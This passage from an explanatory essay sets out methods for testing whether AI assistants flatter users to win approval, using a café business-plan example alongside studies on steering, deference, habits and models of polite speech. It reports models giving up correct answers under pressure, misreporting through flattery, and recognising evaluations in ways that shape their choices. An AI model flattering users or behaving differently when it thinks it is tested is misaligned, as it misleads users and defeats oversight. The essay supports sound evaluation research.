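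A harder problem is that models increasingly notice when someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's researchers examined transcripts from the model's automated audits using tools that read its internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. These audits cover many behaviours besides sycophancy, and cheema complains that the card gives little information about the direction or size of the effect.

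If an assistant recognises a divergent case as a test, the effect on its answer is fairly easy to guess. The bad café plan separates pleasing from helping because the owner would like to hear praise. If the assistant works out that a tester invented the owner, the approval it can win is the tester's, and the tester wants to see a warning. An assistant that seeks approval will then give the warning, just as one that seeks the user's benefit would, so the case no longer distinguishes them. A plan with one glaring error and nothing else in it is easy to recognise as a test. A test that uses a real owner's plan, with its supplier quotes, its optimistic paragraph about the neighbourhood and its seating problem on page six, is much harder to tell from an ordinary request.

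## Ruling out other explanations of a flattering answer

Suppose the assistant takes that realistic plan for an ordinary request and praises it without mentioning the seats. We would expect this reply from an assistant that seeks approval, but one with no interest in approval could also have written it. It may want to help and wrongly believe that the owner is looking for comfort. It may have taken the owner's confidence as evidence that the plan works. It may have missed the flaw, or it may praise everything out of habit. Each explanation predicts something that an approval goal doesn't, so a tester can check them separately.

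### A wrong guess about what the user wants

People who ask whether they handled something badly sometimes want an assessment and sometimes want a kind word. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, proposed that language models flatter people because they guess the kind word too often. (Myra Cheng also led the experiments on quarrels described earlier.)

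The researchers asked models what they assumed about users. In one version, a model read a user's message and listed the three assumptions about that user it considered most likely, with a probability for each. Given a post from someone who ignores reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was annoyed by the reserved spaces, 0.3 that they wanted justification and 0.2 that they were rebelling against rules. In the other version, the model scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine fixed questions, such as whether the user was seeking validation, wanted information or was in the right.

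The team ran the open-ended version on 500 messages from each of six collections. In the three collections about personal advice and quarrels, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase and appeared in 12–16% of the models' answers. For Reddit posts by people whom readers had blamed, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's answers and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a general collection of chatbot conversations, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

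What a model writes about its assumptions may have little to do with how it produces its replies. So the researchers trained linear probes, simple formulas that read a score off a network's internal activity, to predict the assumption scores from the activity of two Llama models. Each probe also picks out a direction in that activity, and the researchers pushed the model along it as it wrote:

steered activity = original activity + α × direction

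A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it. Strengthening assumptions such as "the user wants emotional support" or "the user is in the right" made replies more validating and less direct. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less likely to accept the user's framing. Steering these assumptions lowered a reward model's score for the replies by about 10% at most, while steering against sycophancy directly could cut it by more than half.

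The researchers expected a model to be less sycophantic if it assumed the user wanted objectivity, but strengthening this assumption made its replies more evasive. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. An assistant that thinks the café owner wants an objective review might list the plan's strengths and weaknesses in a balanced tone and never say that it can't work.

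The steering results are good evidence that a model's assumptions about the user affect how much it flatters, but poor evidence that it aims at the user's benefit. An assistant that seeks approval also relies on assumptions about what the user would like to hear, so weakening its assumption that the user wants validation should make it flatter less too. Steering had only small and inconsistent effects on factual questions, perhaps because changing a model's assumptions about the user can't supply knowledge it lacks.

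Cheng, Sieh and colleagues argue that models learn to make such a guess from conversations between people, who expect something different from each other than from an AI. They showed crowdworkers questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, such as whether a CV the writer was embarrassed about looked okay. When asked what the writer was mainly seeking, participants chose reassurance or emotional support over objective advice 94% of the time. When other participants imagined putting the same questions to an AI, they chose reassurance or support 58% of the time. For Reddit posts about quarrels, the figures were 68% and 54%.

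The wording of the questions could account for part of the gap, though, since one group judged what somebody else was "seeking" and the other what they themselves would "expect". Even with an AI, more than half the answers favoured comfort. A model that assumes people want comfort would be right slightly more often than wrong about these questions, but it could be badly wrong about someone about to sign a lease.

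The assistant may flatter the owner because it mistakenly believes the owner wants praise. A tester can check this by correcting the belief and seeing whether the flattery stops. A sincere request for criticism would correct it, but an approval-seeking assistant might also comply. The test works better if the assistant also has reason to think that criticism will lower the owner's approval.

### When the user's opinion is evidence

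The owner has written that twenty seats will be enough. An assistant that knows nothing else about the café should treat this as weak evidence that they will, since owners know things about their premises that a plan leaves out. Changing one's mind in response to an opinion isn't sycophantic if the opinion is informative.

To separate the two, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared models' probability estimates under three conditions. The models estimated the probability of some outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people would find an action morally acceptable. In the neutral condition, the prompt gave only the facts. In the third-party condition, it added that a named stranger believed the outcome would occur. In the user condition, it attributed that belief to the user instead, with the words "I believe". The stranger's opinion and the user's have the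 same content, so any extra shift in the estimate when the opinion is the user's may be sycophancy.

The researchers measured shifts in log-odds, which are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a probability *p*. A shift of 0.62 raises a probability of 50% to 65%, while a shift of 0.075 raises it only to 52%.

| Model | Shift when a stranger holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
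| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Most of GPT-4o mini's shift was deference it would have shown to anybody, but a test that compared only the neutral and user conditions would make it look fairly sycophantic. The small Llama model ignored the stranger and followed the user. All of these models are now old or small, so the method is more useful than the ranking.

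The subtraction could err in either direction. Atwell and colleagues point out that mentioning a stranger's opinion may already hint at the user's, in which case the last column understates sycophancy. The column could also overstate it, because a user sometimes deserves more weight than a stranger, as a café owner does when describing their own café. This hardly applies to guesses about somebody else's negotiation.

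A second measure checks whether a model's estimates fit together. The model states how likely the outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were going to occur, and how likely the evidence would be otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model ought to state after seeing the evidence. Suppose the model's answers are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4 (invented numbers). It should then say

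(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46

The correct figure is 0.46. If the user's opinion moves the model's estimate from 0.6 to 0.7, sycophancy has made the error worse. If the opinion moves it from 0.35 to 0.45, the error shrinks, but only by luck. The results followed this pattern. When GPT-4o mini moved towards the user, its error rose by 0.097 if the model had already gone too far and fell by 0.104 if it hadn't gone far enough. However, the correct figure doesn't account for the opinion itself, so this measure can't show how much weight the opinion deserved.

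Atwell and colleagues also trained a very small Llama model on its own most consistent estimates. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a stranger rose from about zero to 0.66. The model largely stopped favouring the user but started deferring to other people too.

In the café example, a tester can attribute the claim about the seats to the owner in one prompt and to a stranger in another. If the assistant accepts it equally from both, it is probably treating the claim as evidence, even if it gives the claim too much weight. If it accepts the claim only from the owner, and the prompt gives the owner no special knowledge, it isn't treating the claim as evidence. This still doesn't establish an approval goal, because an assistant that thinks the owner wants comfort would also side with the owner and not the stranger. The owner's opinion is weak evidence that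 twenty seats can serve 400 people. A planned takeaway window would be stronger evidence, and an assistant that follows evidence should respond much more to the window than to the owner's confidence.

### Missing the flaw

An assistant can't warn about a problem it hasn't noticed. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs*, Pokharel and Agrawal (2026) separated models that had the right answer and gave it up from models that never had it. They asked three models multiple-choice questions in six languages, then used four kinds of pressure to get each model to reconsider, including flatly stating that the answer was wrong and pleading that reconsidering would mean a lot to the user.

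On a test of common misconceptions, the small model Llama 3.1 8B changed 65% of all its answers under pressure, but only 49% of its correct ones. GPT-5.4-mini changed 31% of all its answers and 21% of its correct ones. Nearly half of GPT-5.4-mini's changes started from a wrong answer. Pokharel and Agrawal call these cases "uninformed deference", which may be too harsh. The user never suggested an alternative, so a model that changed a wrong answer after being told it was wrong may have corrected itself.

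Knowing more didn't always make a model less likely to give way. Qwen 2.5 7B did best in English, where it answered 70% of the misconceptions correctly, but it then abandoned 64% of those correct answers. In Japanese it answered 60% correctly and abandoned only 10% of those. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that models give way more often when their original answer was wrong, but also abandon a fair number of correct answers. Ignorance explains some of what looks like flattery, and a tester has to find out how much in each case.

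A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore counts a question as known only if the model answers it correctly, then does so again with the options in a different order.

For the café, a fairer check than asking about the seating directly is the earlier comparison between the owner and an investor, with the whole plan in both prompts. Asking whether twenty seats can serve 400 people in ten hours is too easy, because the question points to the flaw. An assistant might do the division when asked but never think of it while reading a long plan. If it misses the problem for both the owner and the investor, its praise is evidence about its competence but almost none about its goal.

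### Praise out of habit

Some praise may have no purpose. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", and one of its examples is routine approval of a user's question or plan. Training can strengthen such habits. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined a Mandarin construction that denies one thing to assert another, which models often use where nothing needs denying. In open models, training on example answers and training on preferences both tended to make the construction more common.

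Psychologists tell habits from goal-directed actions by making the outcome worthless, a procedure called outcome devaluation. A rat that presses a lever to get food should stop once it no longer wants the food, whereas a rat that presses out of habit carries on. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) describes a version for AI agents. After training an agent to earn an outcome, the experimenter either sets the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless.

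It is hard to make approval worthless to a finished assistant, because one that wants people to be pleased with it will still want that after being told that ratings no longer count. A tester can instead change what wins approval, for example by giving the user a history of irritation at compliments. Both an assistant that seeks approval and one that wants to help should then drop the compliments. If the assistant still opens with "What a fantastic concept!", the compliment is probably a habit.

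It also helps to judge the opening separately from the verdict. A reply that calls the concept fantastic and then explains that the café can't seat its customers has a silly first line, but it still warns the owner. Habit is a much better explanation for a stock compliment than for a page of detailed advice that avoids the one number showing the plan will fail.

Models can also have habits tied to the wording of a request. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) found such habits in 106 models, which had to answer yes or no about 20 personal decisions between two defensible options, such as what to name a cat. Parikh proposed each option in turn to cancel out the model's own preference. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking "Is Luna the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 percentage points on average compared with asking the question alone, and raised it in all but one of the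 models. But asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average, and by much more in many recent models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often when the user added "right?" and 48 points more often when the user had already settled on an option.

Both wordings reveal what the user hopes to hear. A model that inferred this hope should treat the two alike, whether it aims to please the user or to comfort them. Parikh concludes that models respond to how the request is phrased, but notes that the test can't distinguish a learned cue from a judgement that happens to track the same words. The models could reply only yes or no, and agreeing about a cat's name is harmless, so the result may not carry over to a business plan. Still, it is a good reason to word the owner's request in several ways before inferring a goal.

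### Weighing three explanations at once

Suppose these checks show that the assistant finds the flaw for an investor, gives the owner's opinion no special weight as evidence, and has no fixed habit of praise. Three explanations remain for its behaviour with the owner: it aims at benefit, it aims at approval, or it aims at benefit but mistakenly believes that owners want comfort. Their starting probabilities, invented for this example, are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

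An assistant that aims at benefit flatters the owner of the bad plan with probability 0.1, one that aims at approval with probability 0.8, and one with the mistaken belief with probability 0.75. After a flattering answer, we multiply each starting probability by the probability of flattery:

benefit: 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04

approval: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24

benefit with a mistaken belief: 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225

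Dividing each by their sum, 0.505, gives about 8%, 48% and 45%. In the earlier calculation with only two goals, one flattering answer raised the probability that the assistant aims at approval from 50% to 89%. Here approval is still the most probable single explanation, at 48%, but the two benefit explanations together come to 52%, so the assistant is slightly more likely than not to be trying to help.

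More flattery of the same kind will hardly help the tester distinguish an aim at approval from the mistaken belief, because the two explanations give it such similar probabilities, 0.8 and 0.75. The tester needs a user for whom the explanations predict different answers. Suppose the next owner sincerely asks for criticism but belongs to a group known to give low ratings when criticized, and the assistant knows both facts. An assistant with the mistaken belief no longer has a reason to offer comfort, so it is frank with probability 0.9, as is one that aims at benefit without that belief. An assistant that aims at approval expects a low rating if it is frank, so it is frank with probability only 0.3.

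| Explanation | At the start | After one flattering answer | If the next answer is frank | If the next answer is flattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 40% | 8% | 12% | 2% |
| Approval | 30% | 48% | 23% | 86% |
| Benefit with a mistaken belief | 30% | 45% | 65% | 12% |

A frank answer makes the mistaken belief the leading explanation, at about 65%. Another flattering answer raises approval to about 86%.

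Such users are plausible. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet the participants in their own study were least satisfied with the merits-first version.

Without the information about ratings, the request for criticism would be a weak test. Somebody who asks for criticism usually seems likely to appreciate it, so an assistant that seeks approval would provide it too. If such an assistant were frank with probability 0.85, a frank answer would lower the probability that the assistant being tested seeks approval only from 48% to 46%. A flattering answer would raise it to 58%, but we would rarely see one. For the same reason, an assistant's willingness to "be brutally honest" when invited is weak evidence of what it does for people who haven't asked.

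The 86% figure assumes that the request corrects the mistaken belief. But an assistant might think that the owner's low ratings show what they really want, and that the request is bravado. Or it might accept that the owner wants criticism but believe that beginners do better with encouragement. If an assistant with a mistaken belief were frank only 40% of the time, then after a second flattering answer the probability would be 55% that it aims at approval and 44% that it holds the mistaken belief. The tester can reduce this problem by making the request hard to misread. For example, the owner could say that they lost money on an earlier shop because nobody spoke up, and that they would rather be upset now than go bankrupt next year.

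### Who decides what counts as sycophancy

All of this assumes that we can recognise a flattering answer. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five ways of measuring sycophancy, including invented user profiles, misleading keywords and the question "Are you sure?". They objected that researchers claimed to find sycophancy even though none of the studies they reviewed explicitly measured how people perceived it. They also pointed out that asking "Are you sure?" is hard to distinguish from an ordinary test of whether a model's answers are stable. They recommended that researchers who don't measure perception use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

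Several groups have since measured how people perceive sycophancy. To develop their scale, Rehani and colleagues had 877 people in three samples rate conversations. In one sample, chatbots told to be agreeable and flattering scored 4.09 out of 5 for sycophancy, and those told to challenge the user scored 2.70. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) tested replies that researchers had written at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic, and people's ratings rose with the intended level. So people do notice sycophancy, at least when researchers have made it strong.

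But the people who rated conversations for Rehani and colleagues were onlookers. The person being flattered may mistake the flattery for fairness, as participants in the experiments on quarrels often did. A definition of sycophancy that requires the user to notice it would therefore exclude the most successful flattery.

Users' impressions of a chatbot also mix traits that a tester needs to separate. Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic (correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in two samples). People who saw it as eager to please tended to trust it less, while those who saw it as enthusiastic tended to trust it more. Uncritical agreement was unrelated to trust. A café owner's low score for "flattery" might therefore mean only that the assistant didn't gush.

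The remaining dispute is about where fitting accommodation ends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) counts any active affirmation of the user's views and reasoning as sycophantic. That makes sense in a study of how affirmation affects people over time, but it would include honest praise for a good plan. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* sets a stricter test with three conditions: the user must give some cue, such as a belief or a hope, the answer must move towards it, and that move must make the answer a worse guide to the truth, for example by leaving out a needed correction. Like the technical definition of sycophancy given earlier, these conditions do not include motive.

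In one of its examples, a student says that their adviser is overreacting and that an introduction is clear enough for a top conference. The assistant shows ordinary tact if it praises the introduction's strengths and suggests another check before submission, but it is sycophantic if it agrees that the adviser is too cautious and advises against much revision, because it has no grounds for such certainty.

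Some researchers prefer to judge answers by factual accuracy, which is easier to check. Others prefer to keep a broad list of pleasing behaviours while the field is young, or to set separate standards for areas such as teaching and emotional support. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* argues that checking accuracy alone misses answers that leave the user's assumptions unchallenged, and that its conditions can accommodate different standards in different areas. In a small trial, three annotators applied the conditions to 48 items. Their agreement on the final label was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They agreed least, at 0.46, on whether the user had given a cue.

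## Estimating a mixture of goals from answers

The calculations so far have assumed that an assistant has one main goal, either approval or benefit. But someone who tastes a friend's bad cake usually wants to be both honest and kind, and an assistant could likewise give weight to both the café owner's savings and the owner's reaction. It might warn about a flaw that would ruin the owner but keep quiet about a dull menu. For such an assistant, estimating how much each goal counts makes more sense than picking one.

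Psychologists estimate how much weight people give to different goals by modeling how a speaker with given weights would talk, collecting what real speakers say, and finding the weights that make those answers most probable. This uses Bayes' rule again, with a range of possible weights in place of two rival goals.

### A formula for polite speech

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, worked out such a formula for feedback. Bob recites a poem and asks Ann, who knows a lot about poems, how good it was. Ann may want to tell him the truth, and she may want him to feel good. She may also have a presentational goal, which is a goal about how one is seen by others. Here it is to be seen as having a certain balance of honesty and kindness. The value of a phrase to Ann is

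U = *i* × information + *k* × good feeling + *p* × impression − cost

The weights *i*, *k* and *p* add up to 1, and the cost is a penalty for longer phrases. The other terms are

information = ln P(true quality | phrase)

good feeling = the quality Bob expects after hearing the phrase

impression = ln P(φ | phrase)

The probabilities describe Bob's beliefs. Information is high when the phrase leads him to the rating Ann has in mind. The balance Ann wants to project is φ, which runs from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure honesty. Impression is high when the phrase makes Bob think she has that balance. Bob knows that people are sometimes just being nice, so he has to work out at the same time how good the poem was and how kind Ann was being.

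Ann doesn't always choose the best phrase. The probability that she uses a phrase is proportional to e^(α*U*), so she picks the best one more reliably when α is larger.

### One choice about a one-star cake

A simpler version leaves out impression and cost, and assumes that the listener takes words literally. Suppose a cake deserves one star out of five. *Social reasoning about social reasoning*, a chapter of an online course on such models, gives survey data on how well each phrase fits each rating. "Terrible" scores 0.96 for one star, 0.52 for two stars and very little for the rest, for a total of 1.61. A listener who hears "terrible" and knows nothing else about the cake would give one star a probability of 0.96 / 1.61, or 60%.

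| Phrase | Listener's probability of one star | Information | Stars the listener expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 60% | −0.52 | 1.54 |
| "Not amazing" | 33% | −1.10 | 2.13 |
| "Amazing" | 0.4% | −5.41 | 4.53 |

For a speaker who gives information a weight of 0.4 and good feeling 0.6, the phrases are worth

"terrible": 0.4 × (−0.52) + 0.6 × 1.54 ≈ 0.72

"not amazing": 0.4 × (−1.10) + 0.6 × 2.13 ≈ 0.84

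"amazing": 0.4 × (−5.41) + 0.6 × 4.53 ≈ 0.55

"Not amazing" is the best phrase, and it remains the best if we add the five other phrases that Yoon and colleagues allowed ("bad", "good", "not terrible", "not bad" and "not good"). "Terrible" becomes the best when the weight on information is above about 0.50, and "amazing" does when it is below about 0.36.

We can now infer a speaker's weight from the phrase they choose. If α is 10, the speaker above, who gives information a weight of 0.4, says "not amazing" 58% of the time. A speaker with a weight of 0.7 says it 6% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.2 almost never does. If we first considered these three weights equally likely, hearing "not amazing" would raise the probability of 0.4 from 33% to 91%. We would learn nothing from a review of a five-star cake, as with the good café plan, because "amazing" is then both the most informative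 phrase and the most pleasant, and all three speakers use it about 99% of the time.

The weights also depend on the units. I have counted each star as one unit of good feeling, but the course chapter counts it as 1.25. On that scale, the switch from "not amazing" to "terrible" comes at 0.56 instead of 0.50, although nothing about the speaker has changed. So a weight of 0.5 doesn't mean someone cares equally about truth and kindness. It is safer to compare weights between speakers or situations on the same scale.

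### The same answers can give different weights

Yoon and colleagues tested the full formula on 202 people. Each read 12 scenarios in which Ann, who wanted to be informative, kind or both, judged work that deserved zero to three hearts. Participants chose what she would say from the eight phrases. They chose negated phrases such as "it wasn't terrible" more often when Ann wanted to be both informative and kind about bad work.

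The goals of informing listeners and making them feel good can't easily explain why a speaker would say "not terrible". In the cake example, it isn't the best phrase however those two goals are weighted, because it misleads the listener about as much as praise does and is less pleasant to hear. But it can suggest that the speaker cares about both honesty and kindness. Only the formula with all three goals strongly favoured phrases like this for the worst work.

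Yoon and colleagues also fitted versions with fewer goals to the same answers. The table gives the weight on information in each version.

| Goals in the formula | Ann wants to inform | Ann wants to be kind | Ann wants both | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information, feeling, impression | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 97% |
| Information, impression | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 96% |
| Information, feeling | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 92% |

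All three versions fit well, yet the estimated weight on information when Ann wants both is 0.36, 0.54 or 0.64, depending on the version. A comparison that penalises flexible formulas favoured the full version by at least 50,000 to 1, which is a good reason to prefer its weights. But the comparison covered only combinations of these three goals, and including a fourth could change the weights again.

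Strangely, the full version puts the largest weight, 0.62, on impression when Ann wants only to give accurate feedback. Someone who got that figure for an assistant might conclude that it cares mostly about appearances, though it was instructed to be accurate.

The estimates also depend on what the words are taken to mean. Yoon and colleagues used a survey to set each word's meaning and allowed for uncertainty about the survey proportions. A later computer-checked version of the formula, also titled *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, fixes the meanings at the exact proportions. The main finding was that the formula favors "not terrible" over "terrible" for the worst work when Ann wants both. That preference is no longer clear with fixed meanings and a coarser scale for φ.

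### Fitting the formula to language models

*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave the same task to AI systems from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The 13 vignettes were about things like cakes, poems and presentations, now rated from one to five stars. Each prompt stated what the speaker really thought, such as "1 star", and asked the system to choose one of the eight phrases. This rules out one rival explanation for flattery, that the system missed the flaw.

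In a separate task, the researchers asked each system whether a speaker who gave a certain rating thought the cake was, say, terrible. They used the yes or no answers to estimate how that system interpreted the words, then searched for the weights, φ and α that best explained its choices. On answers held back from the fitting, the estimated values had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for values picked at random. The formula therefore captured some of the pattern in the choices, though the error for random values was also fairly low.

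For a human baseline, Murthy and colleagues used the weights from Yoon's participants, which changed only moderately between goals, with φ staying between 0.36 and 0.49. The AI systems' weights changed much more. Telling them to be informative sharply raised φ and the weight on information, while telling them to make someone feel good sharply lowered φ. Murthy and Qian (2025) summarise the work in *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, noting that the default answers often favoured information but that simple prompts could change this drastically. The weights therefore depend partly on the prompt, and an estimate made under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

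The researchers also varied how much reasoning the systems could do before answering. With no special instructions, φ was 0.23 higher for systems with a small reasoning budget than for those with none. A medium budget added nothing further. The weight on information also rose for Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, but not significantly for Google's. The systems with and without reasoning were different models, so the comparison doesn't establish that reasoning makes an assistant more honest. OpenAI's pair, for example, was GPT-4o and o4-mini, which differ in much more than reasoning time. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones.

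### A proposed signature of sycophancy

Murthy and colleagues suggested that sycophancy would appear as a low φ and a high weight on impression, with low weights on both information and good feeling. A speaker with this pattern wants to look kind more than to inform anybody or make them feel better. All three companies' systems moved to this pattern when told to be an assistant that wants to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback. The largest change came between no reasoning and a small reasoning budget.

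That is weak support for the signature, because the researchers produced the pattern with an instruction rather than finding it in assistants already known to be sycophantic. They do propose testing models trained to be sycophantic. It is also odd that the weight on good feeling stayed low when the instruction was to make people feel good. One possible reason is that a speaker who wants to look kind and one who wants to please choose much the same phrases, such as "amazing", so the fitting may not reliably separate the two weights.

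None of these weights is a weight on approval, either. Good feeling is about how highly the listener thinks of the cake, and impression is about what the listener believes about the speaker's motives. A café owner could be pleased with the plan, believe the assistant is kind, and still give the assistant one star for being slow. The person who baked the cake in the vignettes also isn't the person using the AI system. Some prompts asked what Ann would say to Bob, and the answers may reflect only how the system thinks people talk, not its own aims.

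Being informative isn't the same as benefiting the user either. Yoon and colleagues point out that someone who wants to *appear* informative should be more negative than someone who is simply being informative. A harsh review of the café plan could therefore come from an assistant that wants the owner to admire its honesty.

### What training did to the weights

Murthy and colleagues then trained eight small open models and fitted the formula at intervals during training. The eight models covered every combination of two starting models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods. One dataset, UltraFeedback, rewards qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. The other, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, puts more emphasis on harmlessness.

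As expected, training on UltraFeedback led to more weight on information, and training on HH-RLHF led to more weight on good feeling. But the starting model seemed to matter more. The weight on information was higher for Qwen than for Llama throughout, and training both on the same data didn't close the gap. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training.

If this holds for larger models, someone choosing starting odds for an assistant should consider how the model behaved before it was trained on ratings, as well as what the raters rewarded. Claude 2 is consistent with this, since it was already sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. But the result comes from only two starting models, and each training run went through the preference data only once. The reward model used in half of the runs had also learned from parts of both datasets, which would have made the datasets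 look more alike than they are.

### Watching someone with and without an audience

A wish to make a good impression should affect what people do most when someone is watching. In *Action understanding with presentational goals*, Btesh, Wu and Gerstenberg (2026) studied how people use this to work out what others want. They showed 100 people 16 short picture stories about three characters, Red, Green and Purple. In each story, Red and Green first choose between an apple and an orange while Purple watches, so everybody learns which fruit Red and Green each prefer. Red then picks a fruit before Green does while Purple is away, and picks again while Purple watches. Participants judged how Red felt about Green, how much Red cared what Purple thought, and what Red wanted Purple to think.

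The researchers' formula for the value of a fruit to Red is, in slightly simplified form,

U = Red's enjoyment − β × Green's loss − δ × D

Here β is how much Red cares about Green, from −1 (wishing Green harm) to 1 (wishing Green well), and δ is how much Red cares about Purple's opinion. D measures the gap between what Purple would believe about β after seeing the choice and what Red wants Purple to believe. Red may want to look kind, indifferent or even hostile.

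Suppose, with invented numbers, that Red and Green both prefer apples. An apple is worth 1 to Red and an orange 0, Green loses 1 if Red takes the apple, and Red's β is 0.5. With Purple away, the apple is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to Red and the orange 0, before we subtract D. Purple can't learn anything from a choice made out of sight, so D is the same for both fruits, and the apple stays ahead by 0.5 however much Red cares about Purple's opinion.

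With Purple watching, D might be 1.2 if Red takes the apple and 0.3 if Red takes the orange. If δ is 0.8, the apple is now worth 0.5 − 0.96 = −0.46 and the orange is worth 0 − 0.24 = −0.24, so Red takes the orange.

Only the watched choice therefore gives evidence about δ. It isn't enough by itself, since a Red who cared about Green would also take the orange. We can estimate β separately from the private choice, then check whether β alone explains the watched choice.

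Participants' judgements followed this logic in many ways. When Red took the apple in private and the orange in front of Purple, participants thought Red wanted to look good and were unsure whether Red liked Green. When Red did the reverse, they thought Red liked Green and was hiding it.

The formula's predictions correlated strongly with people's average judgements of how Red felt about Green (0.88) and of what Red wanted Purple to think (0.96), but less strongly with their judgements of how much Red cared about Purple's opinion (0.52). When the researchers fitted the formula to half the stories and predicted the other half, this last correlation was typically 0.43 and sometimes negative. Over all the stories, it rose from 0.52 to 0.63 when they assumed people had taken the question to mean "how much does Red want to look kind?"

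The correlation with participants' answers reached 0.97 only when the researchers added a simple rule: Red cares what Purple thinks if Red's choice changes when Purple is watching, and otherwise doesn't. In the best fit, about a third of people's answers followed the rule. The researchers hadn't planned the rule and added it because the original formula did so badly on this question, so it needs to be tested in a new experiment. The correlations also measure agreement with participants, not with the truth, because Red is a drawing and has no goals.

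The rule is a useful guide to what to look for, but it can miss a motive when another motive leads to the same action. A Red who likes Green and also badly wants Purple to notice will take the orange both times, and the rule will estimate the wish to be noticed at zero. Similarly, an assistant that warned the owner whether or not anyone could rate it might still have a strong wish for approval that also favored giving the warning.

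### When an opinion can't change

Approval can stop mattering even while the observer is present. In *Taking others for granted* (2025), Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg had 99 people play a game in which a character asked them to deliver something on the way to a meeting. Delivering it made them late and angered their boss. The character could see which road they took, but one road left it unclear whether they had made the delivery. Some characters changed their opinion of the player easily, some reluctantly, and some never.

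Players made the delivery 79% of the time for characters whose opinion changed easily and 63% for those whose opinion never changed. They also delivered less often to characters who already trusted them (50%) than to those with a neutral opinion (79%). When the character was away and would see nothing, players chose much more punctual routes.

About 16 percentage points of the deliveries therefore depended on being able to change the character's mind. The other 63 points had some other cause, perhaps concern for the character or a sense of duty to keep a promise. The study's formula, which is similar to the one for the fruit stories, explained 76% of the variation in choices for half the players but only 22% for the other half. So a reasonable formula can fail for half the people it is applied to, even though we understand people's goals fairly well.

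### Varying whether anyone can approve

For an assistant, the lesson is to change whether approval is available and leave everything else alone. The fixed five-star rating described earlier does this, and we can use it to estimate a mixture. Suppose an assistant warns about the bad café plan in 40% of trials when the owner can still rate it and in 80% when the rating is fixed (the numbers are invented). In a formula of this kind, the log-odds of a warning equal the pull of benefit minus the pull of approval:

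rating fixed: ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39, all from benefit

rating open: ln(0.4 / 0.6) ≈ −0.41, from benefit minus approval

The pull of approval is therefore about 1.39 + 0.41 = 1.8, roughly 1.3 times the pull of benefit for this plan. Each pull is a weight multiplied by what is at stake. An assistant that puts little weight on approval could still be pulled strongly toward it if the warning would lower its rating by four stars. To separate the weights from the stakes, a tester would need several plans with different gaps in ratings and different losses for the owner. A habit of praise would also distort the sum by lowering the first figure, making the assistant seem to care less about benefit than it does.

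Removing the audience entirely is harder. When Purple walks away, Green still gets the apple, because Purple judges and Green benefits. An assistant's user usually does both. If nobody ever reads the warning about the seats, nobody can approve of it or save money because of it, so even an assistant that cared only about benefit would have no reason to write it.

A tester has to separate benefiting the user from winning the user's approval. For example, the assistant could fill in a form that a bank's software uses to decide whether to release the owner's loan, with no record of who filled it in. The owner would benefit from an accurate form without knowing that the assistant had completed it. But filling in a form is a different task from talking to a nervous owner, so the tester should also try the form with the assistant's name on it.

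The assistant must also believe the set-up. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) distinguishes a system that has been told nothing about observers from one that believes it is alone. Leaving Purple out of the prompt only tells the assistant nothing about observers. Writing "nobody will read this" goes further, but an assistant might reasonably expect whoever wrote that sentence to look at the result. It has little reason from its training to think otherwise, since the answers that shaped it in reinforcement learning were scored.

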